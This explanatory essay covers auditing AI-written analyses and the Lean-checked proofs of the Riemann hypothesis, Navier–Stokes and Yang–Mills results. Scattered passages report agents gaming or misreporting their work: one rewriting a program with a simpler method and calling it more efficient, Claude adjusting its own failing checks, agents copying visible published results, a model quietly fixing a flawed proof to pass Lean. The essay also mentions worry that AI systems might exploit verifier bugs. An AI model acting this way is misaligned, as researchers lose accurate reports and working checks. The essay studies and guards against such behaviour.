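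Joining two tables is a common source of silent errors. Suppose a trial of a blood-pressure drug has 1,000 patients, and the main table has one row per patient, with their final blood pressure. A researcher asks an AI agent to add the name of each patient's clinic, which is in a table of visits. The agent joins the tables by patient number. Because some patients came several times, the result has 1,800 rows, and a patient with four visits now has four rows with the same blood pressure. The software gives no warning because the join is valid code.

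If the agent now compares the two groups as though every row were a different person, the standard error, which measures how uncertain the result is, comes out too small. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and each group has 500 patients, the correct standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/500), or 0.95 mmHg. Using the 900 rows in each group, the agent instead calculates 15 × √(2/900), or 0.71 mmHg, which is about 25% too small. If the drug group's average is 1.6 mmHg lower, the agent gets a p-value of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.09, making an inconclusive trial look successful.

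The error can be worse than this, because patients with many visits also count for more in the average. Suppose 500 patients came once, 300 twice, 100 three times and 100 four times. For a simple average, the number of patients that the rows are really worth is the square of the number of rows, divided by the sum of the squared visit counts:

1,800² / (500 × 1² + 300 × 2² + 100 × 3² + 100 × 4²) = 1,800² / 4,200 ≈ 771

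The reported standard error is then about 35% below the true uncertainty of the duplicated analysis, and about 20% of useless drugs would appear effective in a test with a 5% threshold. If patients with many visits are also sicker, the estimated effect may be wrong too.

### Four ways to catch it

**Row counts.** The simplest check is to print the number of rows before and after the join. A jump from 1,000 to 1,800 is easy to notice, but the count can also stay the same by accident. If the join drops 300 of the 1,000 patients because they never visited a clinic, and the other 700 made 1,000 visits between them, the new table also has 1,000 rows. Counting distinct patients as well would show that only 700 remain.

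An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. Here it would check that the joined table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 distinct patients. It works every time the program runs, including after someone updates the data, and doesn't rely on anyone noticing a wrong count. However, the agent that wrote the code can also edit the assertion when it fails, much as Claude adjusted its own checks in Schwartz's physics project. The auditor can test the assertion by duplicating a patient and confirming that the program stops.

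**Simulated data with a known effect.** The analyst invents patients, their visits and the drug's effect, then runs the whole program on this data, including the join. If the invented drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the program should estimate about 10. In this case it will do so even with the duplicated rows, so a single run would miss the error. The analyst has to repeat the simulation many times and check the uncertainty as well as the estimates. In 200 simulated trials of a drug with no effect, about 10 should be significant at the 5% level, but with the visits distributed as above, about 40 would be.

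The simulated data has to include repeat visits, as the real data does. If the analyst invents only one visit per patient, the join works correctly and the test misses the error. Shuffling the real data can also miss it. If the analyst shuffles the drug and placebo labels among patients before the join, the error shows up as too many significant results. If they shuffle the labels among the 1,800 rows after the join, copies of the same patient end up in different groups and the test no longer shows the error. Whoever designs these tests has to know that patients can come back.

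In a second implementation, another analyst or an AI agent writes the program again from the written plan, without seeing the original code or results. If the two programs give different results, at least one is wrong or the plan is ambiguous.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce 48 economics and political science papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. A language model first extracted the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in the tables. Agents then wrote new programs from this description and the original data. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the published ones 85% to 91% of the time. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, over 80% of estimates were within 1.96 of the original standard errors from the published values.

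When results differed, the most common reason was that the paper had not fully described its methods. Mistakes by the agents were less common. An AI model made these diagnoses, however. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate and does not prove that the original code is wrong. Kohler and colleagues found in early trials that agents often copied the published results if they could see them.

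This check can miss the duplicated patients if the checker compares only the main estimates, because both programs might report a difference of about 1.6 mmHg. The number of observations (1,000 against 1,800) and the standard errors would differ, so the checker has to compare those as well.

### An audit from the question to the sentence

An auditor should generally follow the order of the analysis, because errors in one step carry into later ones. Waiting until late in the audit to look at the published numbers is also better. Claude Code was less likely to notice missing data when it could read the paper, and human auditors may also be quicker to accept a calculation that gives the number they expect.

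The audit starts with the question the analysis is meant to answer. "Does the drug work?" has to become a comparison of particular patients, on a particular measurement, at a particular time. A tool can list the columns that the code uses, but someone who knows the trial has to confirm that they measure the right thing. Kosmos tried to determine whether cooled mouse brains were making more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from scratch or recycling old ones. The dataset contained amounts at a single moment and no rates of production. Mitchener and colleagues concede that these data could not settle the question, even with correct code.

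The next step is data preparation, which covers joins, units, missing values and newly calculated variables. Tools do much of this well, such as counting rows, finding duplicates and listing impossible values. They can flag a blood pressure of 999, but a person has to know whether it is a typing error or the clinic's code for a missed measurement. Before one Kosmos run on solar cells, the scientists warned in their instructions that Kosmos had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of how much of a cell's potential power it delivers. They told it to use the values in their table if its own differed, unless it could demonstrate the cause of the difference. They could give this instruction because they already knew what the values should be. Data preparation can also change the findings, as it did in early runs for three of Kosmos's discoveries, which gave different results depending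 on how the input data had been processed.

The auditor then looks at exclusions. A tool can print how many patients remain after each filter and which ones it removed, but whether a filter is justified depends on the subject. Leaving out everyone who stopped taking the drug will make it look better than it is if they stopped because of side effects or because it did not help. Joins can also exclude people, as with the 300 patients who never visited a clinic, so the auditor has to look for exclusions that nobody intended.

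At the model stage, the auditor compares the code's calculation with the plan. An AI agent can translate a regression command into ordinary language and check that the outcome and control variables match the plan. Some studies in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had standard errors or control variables that did not match the article. Someone with statistical training has to decide whether the method suits the data, for instance whether it treats several rows from one patient as related. They also have to ask how many other models the analyst tried and whether test data leaked into the training data.

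Checking the output means comparing the numbers in the paper with the numbers the code produced. This is the most mechanical step, and software can do nearly all of it. The comparison catches mistakes such as −0.034 in a table where the code gave 0.034, a sign error that can reverse a study's conclusion.

The last thing to check is the sentence in the paper. In the trial, the correct result is a reduction of 1.6 mmHg with a 95% range from −0.3 to 3.5. "The drug lowers blood pressure" is too strong, because the data are also compatible with no effect. A conclusion from Kosmos was harder to check. Kosmos found that one type of fat made up 31.0% of a certain group of fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones, and concluded that the brain was changing its composition in a way that could help protect its membranes. The grader doubted that such a small change mattered, partly because the percentage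 in untreated mice was in between. To judge this, the grader needed to know what else is in a cell membrane, which no test of the code would have shown.

### More code than anyone can read

The papers Kohler and colleagues studied came with an average of 5,599 lines of code. A Kosmos run produces over seven times as much in 12 hours or less. To estimate the work involved, Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert needs two hours for each data analysis. An average run contains 166 analyses. At that rate, repeating them all, as the graders did for their sample, would take 332 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work.

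The replication experiment gives the best indication of what people miss under time pressure, although the code it tested was written by people. Three-person teams with a whole working day missed most of the known errors, and the teams that used ChatGPT missed important ones more often. In an exploratory analysis, the AI-assisted teams found as many data preparation errors as the human-only teams but about 0.6 fewer regression errors per team, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and kept control of the ideas. They already knew the main results, which may have influenced their explanations.

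AI-written code can also be hard to review because it looks finished. Kong and colleagues warn that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Trehan and Chopra saw this happen in a failed project that was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a particular method of searching for good actions. When training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps, the agent rewrote the program with a simpler standard method and described the change as more efficient. Someone who read the new program without comparing it with the plan could have found it sensible. Trehan and Chopra responded by making the agent write the code first and check it before running anything.

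When auditors can't read all the code, they will usually catch more errors by reading the shared data preparation first, and then the analyses behind the claims that people intend to use, than by reading the same amount of code at random. Suppose that one of 166 analyses contains a serious error. An auditor who reads 30 at random has only an 18% chance of finding it. But if all 166 start from the same prepared table, a bad join in that table affects all of them, and the auditor can find it by checking a single step.

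## Formal proof: the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It has about 17 million lines of code, about 400 times as many as in an average Kosmos run. By the next day other people had used several programs to check every step, although nobody had read the whole proof.

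The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a point on a plane) and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine how far the count of primes differs from its estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that some of these zeros, called trivial, fall at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part (the first coordinate) is ½. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that trillions of zeros lie on this line, but there are infinitely many zeros, so no such count can prove the hypothesis.

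Alpöge published no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge also had a prose version, drafted with Claude, but did not release it. It ran past 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

### How Lean checks a proof

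Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a two-line theorem:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The proof goes on the second line, where `sorry` marks a gap. Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of any statement, even 2 = 3, but gives a warning. If the writer replaces `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, Lean works out both sides and checks that they are the same, so `rfl` fails for 2 = 3.

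Every object in Lean has a type. The number 2 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement such as 2 = 2 is also a type, and a proof of it is an object, or term, of that type. Lean therefore checks a proof just by checking that a term has the type its author claims, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a function returns a number rather than text. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every *n* is a function that takes *n* and returns a proof for that *n*. Long proofs combine such functions, using the output of one as the input to another.

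Few people write these terms by hand. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* explains that a large program, the elaborator, translates shortcuts such as `rfl` into full terms, and a small one, the kernel, checks them. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so the elaborator doesn't have to be trustworthy.

The kernel also accepts axioms, which are statements without proofs. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty. Anyone can declare another axiom, and a person who declared 2 = 3 could prove anything, including the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list includes any leftover `sorry`.

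### Four criteria

On 21 November the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified Alpöge's proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must match the ordinary one, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid and not exploit a flaw in Lean. Buzzard published the criteria eight days before Alpöge released the proof, so nobody could have fitted them to it.

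Buzzard gives a formal statement of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Alpöge used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½. The "+ 1" makes the second set of exclusions begin at −2, since *n* can be 0. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value everywhere.

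A mistake that makes a statement false, like the one in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, is fairly safe, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too weak. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis covered only points with a real part above 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, it would be true and easy to prove, but the proof would not settle the hypothesis.

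**Compiling.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also compiled the library. Compiling a proof this long takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

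Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a stranger's proof could in principle delete files or interfere with the check. Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Maier reports that volunteers therefore rebuilt the library in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same proof.

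A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` might not state the Riemann hypothesis. The library's author could have redefined a symbol, or placed contradictory assumptions above the theorem, from which anything can be proved. Jason Rute raised the second possibility in a discussion among Lean users and considered it rare so far (Rute, 2025).

To rule out such tricks, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statements, with `sorry` for proofs, and imports nothing except Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, then compared this file with Alpöge's library, and the theorems matched in both comparisons. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

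**A valid proof.** The five main theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four extensions of it) depend only on the three standard axioms. For the remaining checks, volunteers exported the proof to a 61.6-gigabyte data file. The file contains terms to check and no code to run, so nothing hidden in the Lean source could affect a program reading it. The table shows the state of Sutherland's checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

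| Checker | What it checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
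| con-leche and con-ron, older versions shipped with Lean | Export | Declined, because they did not support one construction in the proof |
| Lean's own kernel, ordinary and hardened versions | Export | Still running |

### Why so many checkers

Lean's kernel has had bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to, but he still regarded the bugs as urgent.

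Independent kernels help because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, especially if different people wrote them in different programming languages. But they all implement the same logic, so their agreement is little evidence that the logic is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Con-leche as the first Lean kernel with a proof of its own consistency. Whatever Con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Con-ron is a translation of Con-leche into Rust, which guards against bugs in Lean's compiler.

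The checking is somewhat circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the official kernel could have let a bad consistency proof through. Even so, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, all on the same day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That overlooks the possibility that the formal statement doesn't correctly express the Riemann hypothesis, which no kernel can check.

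Robin's inequality gives some independent reassurance about the statement. The inequality is that the sum of the divisors of a whole number *n* is less than *e*^γ *n* ln ln *n*, where γ is about 0.577. It fails for 5,040, whose divisors add up to 19,344 against a bound of about 19,237, and holds for 10,080, whose divisors add up to 39,312 against a bound of about 39,877. Mathematicians have long known that it holds for every *n* above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean work to derive the inequality for all these *n*, and that the result passed a full Comparator run. Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read Robin's inequality instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

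### What was unfinished, and where the proof stands

The communities issued their certificate before all the runs had finished. According to Maier, on the morning of 22 November Lean's official kernel was still checking the export, and Comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not finished its kernel stage. The certificate lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, which is hard to reconcile with Maier's account, though that kernel had accepted all the compiled files. The unfinished runs made little practical difference, since nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the same export.

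A much shorter proof soon made those runs less important. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the library, published as *grh-lean* (lsernau). According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the new version has about 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million, and an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in an hour or two. A volunteer project had tried to shrink the original by deleting code the final theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. The short version passed Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron.

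No mathematician has yet read the whole proof. Scaling down from the 250,000 pages, ITHome estimates that it would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The conversion is crude, but a mathematician could read 1,300 pages in a few months.

Human explanations have begun to appear. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, ran his own full set of checks and wrote a guide to the argument with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. He calls the 265-page second version of the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a work in progress. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The guide therefore explains how the parts fit together but does not yet prove anything about the zeta function on its own.

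There may also be a second proof. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, it will confirm the theorem with a proof that people can follow, but it won't confirm Alpöge's argument.

### What the people involved had to know

Compiling the library and comparing the statements took computing skill. Sutherland and Rubinstein are both mathematicians, but they ran their checks with Claude Code, and Sutherland's instructions for repeating them require no number theory. A reader downloads two files, compares their digital fingerprints with the published ones and runs a few commands on a machine with enough memory. Although a Claude product helped to check a proof by Claude, the result of a run does not depend on who types the commands,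 and dozens of people obtained the same export.

Vetting the statement took number theory, but most of that work was already done. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding the zeta function and its relatives to Mathlib, along with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Their article was published sixteen months before Alpöge's release. They used these definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, which is a good test because a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked the proof. In November, people still reread the definitions by hand, which takes some knowledge of complex numbers and Lean's notation, but far less than research on the zeta function does.

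Writing the kernels required a third kind of knowledge, of logic and software. Their developers had mostly done this work in advance too, though Breitner finished con-leche only a few months before it was needed.

None of these people needed to be able to find the proof. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, and Mint (2026) quotes his admission that he released the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". There is a precedent from 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had doubts about a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's and asked Lean users to check it. According to Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. The Riemann case differs because nobody had read the argument in any form. Commelin's team was working from a proof that Scholze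 could explain, and Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's last theorem, which Anthropic says took 11 days, followed mathematics that people had already read and accepted.

Checking proofs in Lean is becoming easier for mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Mathematicians checking their own work know what the theorem should state, which Lean's kernel can't determine.

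### Statements that nobody has vetted

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because Mathlib already contained a definition of it that experts had examined. Many important statements lack such a definition. According to Buzzard, the Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. To know whether a proof of that statement proves the Hodge conjecture, a person has to read those lines or trust someone who has.

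The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

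This is decent evidence that no definition describes the wrong group. If one did, the right group would usually be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. It is much weaker evidence that no definition is too broad. If one entry were defined so loosely that it covered many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Someone who knows the groups has to read the definitions to find that mistake.

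Sometimes the formal statement is not meant to be the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a narrower corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code proved the conjecture, and would need to compare the two statements to notice the difference. Even where the statements agree, the written proof can differ from the formal one.

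The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland's log also covers the four extensions, but these concern one family of functions related to zeta, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a much broader claim.

### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. Those who accept it usually point out that human readers are less reliable than a kernel. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who leads a project to put the prime number theorem into Lean, told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am", as Hindustan Times reports. Sutherland put the chance of anything fishy at about zero.

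An earlier case gives them some support. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to check it by machine, which took until 2014.

Machine checking also has an advantage over expert reading because claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand is right. If expert readers accept one wrong proof in ten, a proof they accept has only about a 1% chance of being right. If the kernels and the comparison together accept one wrong proof in a million, the chance is 99.9%.

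Suspicion about motives matters less here than it would for most company announcements, because outsiders can repeat the checks without relying on Alpöge or the Lean developers. Alpöge posted his note a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though he denies that the timing was cynical, and the Lean developers also have a reputation to protect.

Critics mostly object that the proof adds little understanding, not that the theorem might be false. Mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true for decades, so confirmation alone tells them little, although it does put the many results that assume the hypothesis on firm ground. They wanted the new mathematics that a proof was supposed to require, a point Terence Tao made in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, told Scientific American that a proof that was both correct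 and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* repeats the passage. The proof's 175,187 uncommented files do not provide that dictionary. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did.

Some mathematicians object to AI more broadly. De Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that Scholze has sworn never to use AI. Yet Scholze asked for a machine check in 2020, so a mathematician can trust the kernel and still not want a machine to write the proof.

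The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, will not consider one until it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and a series of talks, and he expects others to greatly simplify the argument first.

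## When the formal proof and the written proof differ: Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

Alpöge released his Lean proof without a paper, so there was no written argument for it to differ from. OpenAI has often published a Lean proof and a paper together. The Lean proof checks the theorem, but it may use a different argument from the paper's. In that case the paper's argument remains unchecked, even though readers naturally take the Lean proof as a check on the paper.

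This happened with OpenAI's best-known result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a fluid that starts at rest until a smooth outside force sets off a vortex. The vortex narrows and stretches as it speeds up, and the speed becomes infinite after a finite time, although the total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the argument some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The paper is 166 pages long, according to The Rundown AI.

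### A wrong proof with a correct translation

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code. They introduce the problem with a school-level example, the fact that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1, the product is −1 and the factor *x* − 1 is negative.

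They asked Astra to write this argument as Lean code that compiles. Astra returned a proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted it. Someone who looked only at Lean's result would conclude that the original proof was right.

A Lean proof that uses the false factorisation won't compile, so Astra had to change the argument to produce working code. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. The loop checks that the code proves the theorem but not that it follows the paper, so a flaw in the paper can lead the system to a different proof.

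This problem gets worse as models get stronger, because a model that can prove a theorem by itself can produce a formal proof even when the written one is flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 papers each state a true theorem, that 60 of the written proofs are correct, and that the formal versions of those 60 always compile in Lean. If the model cannot repair flawed proofs, only those 60 papers pass, and passing shows that the written proof is correct. If it can repair 30 of the 40 flawed proofs, 90 papers pass, but only two-thirds of them have correct written proofs. If it can repair all 40, every paper passes, and the Lean check gives no information about which written proofs are correct.

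A formal proof can take a different route from the written one without being wrong. In another of their examples, both proofs are correct. The theorem is that when a symmetric table of numbers is multiplied by itself, the diagonal of the result never has a negative sum. The written proof first rotates the coordinates to simplify the table. Astra's Lean version skipped the rotation and showed directly that the sum consists of squares.

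### Four derivatives on paper, five in Lean

The Navier–Stokes paper contains a lemma about solving the equation *N*φ = *F*, where *F* is a periodic function of two variables and *N* is the derivative along a fixed direction *v*. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its first *m* derivatives by the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives.

Writing *F* as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* made up of two whole numbers, shows where the 4 comes from. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the strength of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Solving the equation divides each wave by a number proportional to *v*·*k*, which can be small enough to strengthen the wave by a factor of up to about |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*, so each wave ends up with strength at most about 1/|*k*|³. The number of frequencies at distance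 *r* from zero grows in proportion to *r*, so the bound on the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³, or 1/*r*², which is finite. With three extra derivatives instead of four, the bound would behave like the sum of 1/*r*, which grows without limit.

The corresponding Lean theorem requires *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*. The waves then shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, and the sum converges more easily. The written estimate has the same conclusion but requires fewer derivatives, so the Lean theorem is weaker and does not confirm the lemma as the paper states it.

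This mismatch looks harmless, since the count above supports the written lemma and the weaker version, with its extra derivative, was enough for the Lean proof of the final theorem. A bigger difference occurs in the passage showing that two solutions with the same starting state and force must coincide. The paper needs this result because a second solution that stayed smooth would undermine its claim of a breakdown.

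Part of that passage bounds the effect of pressure in a large region of radius *R*. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much the two solutions' velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, so the two are hard to compare. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem together with another inequality, probably because a Lean proof cannot rely on a citation. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

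Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about both passages, and it found the differences in about three minutes each time. Their prompts mentioned a concern about mistranslation, which can push a model towards finding fault, so the comparison they then did by hand is better evidence. They call that work delicate and very time-consuming. They present only two passages from a long paper, too few to estimate how common such differences are. From a preliminary look, they also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

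They explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one of them, so specialists still have to referee the paper in the ordinary way. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which is fair for the main theorem but too broad for the lemmas.

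### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation by an AI system is "harder than any computational problem". They support this with the example of a textbook passage that defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution in whole numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial if *r* exists, but the passage assumes this without saying so.

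Now let the equation be *x* + *y* = *n*. Every *n* has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and *r* is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse the passage. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the author's definition of *r* fails.

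The problem in this equation is easy to spot, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that for equations with nine or more unknowns besides *n*, no program can always tell whether the number exists. This holds even for a program given answers to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can solve. By making the definition more elaborate, Bastounis and colleagues get questions at every level of a standard ranking of difficulty.

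The proof applies only to a translator that must handle every possible text and always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a justified refusal. It does not cover a translator that can sometimes answer "cannot tell". Nor does it show that any particular paper is untranslatable, just as the halting problem does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program will finish. A translator could also write "suppose such an *n* exists" into the Lean statement and leave a person to judge the assumption. The loop that stops as soon as Lean accepts is enough to explain the Navier–Stokes mismatch. The theorem does not explain it, since nothing in the lemma about derivatives is undefined.

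Meta's work on textbooks is better evidence of the practical difficulty. In spring 2026 its researchers announced Lean versions of material from 26 mathematics textbooks, in about 500,000 lines of code, and relied mainly on AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Lean accepted all the code, but users soon disputed the translations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find one without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the successes in algebraic geometry seemed to be exactly the results already in Mathlib. These are forum comments, but they are specific.

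### Five physicists and a million lines

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its proof about Yang–Mills theory before the public could see it. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known forces, all but gravity. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning it is consistent without any simplifying approximation, and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the written proof dates from 9 September and the Lean version was completed on 16 October.

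OpenAI left the release of the material to five physicists led by David Gross. Mint reported that on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied, having checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published the code, about a million lines, but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

First Proof's referees had to follow an argument to accept it, but the physicists needed only to judge what the theorem stated, because they could rely on Lean to check the steps. They were well placed to judge the statement because one of them, Jaffe, had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten. Witten, who was not on the committee, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

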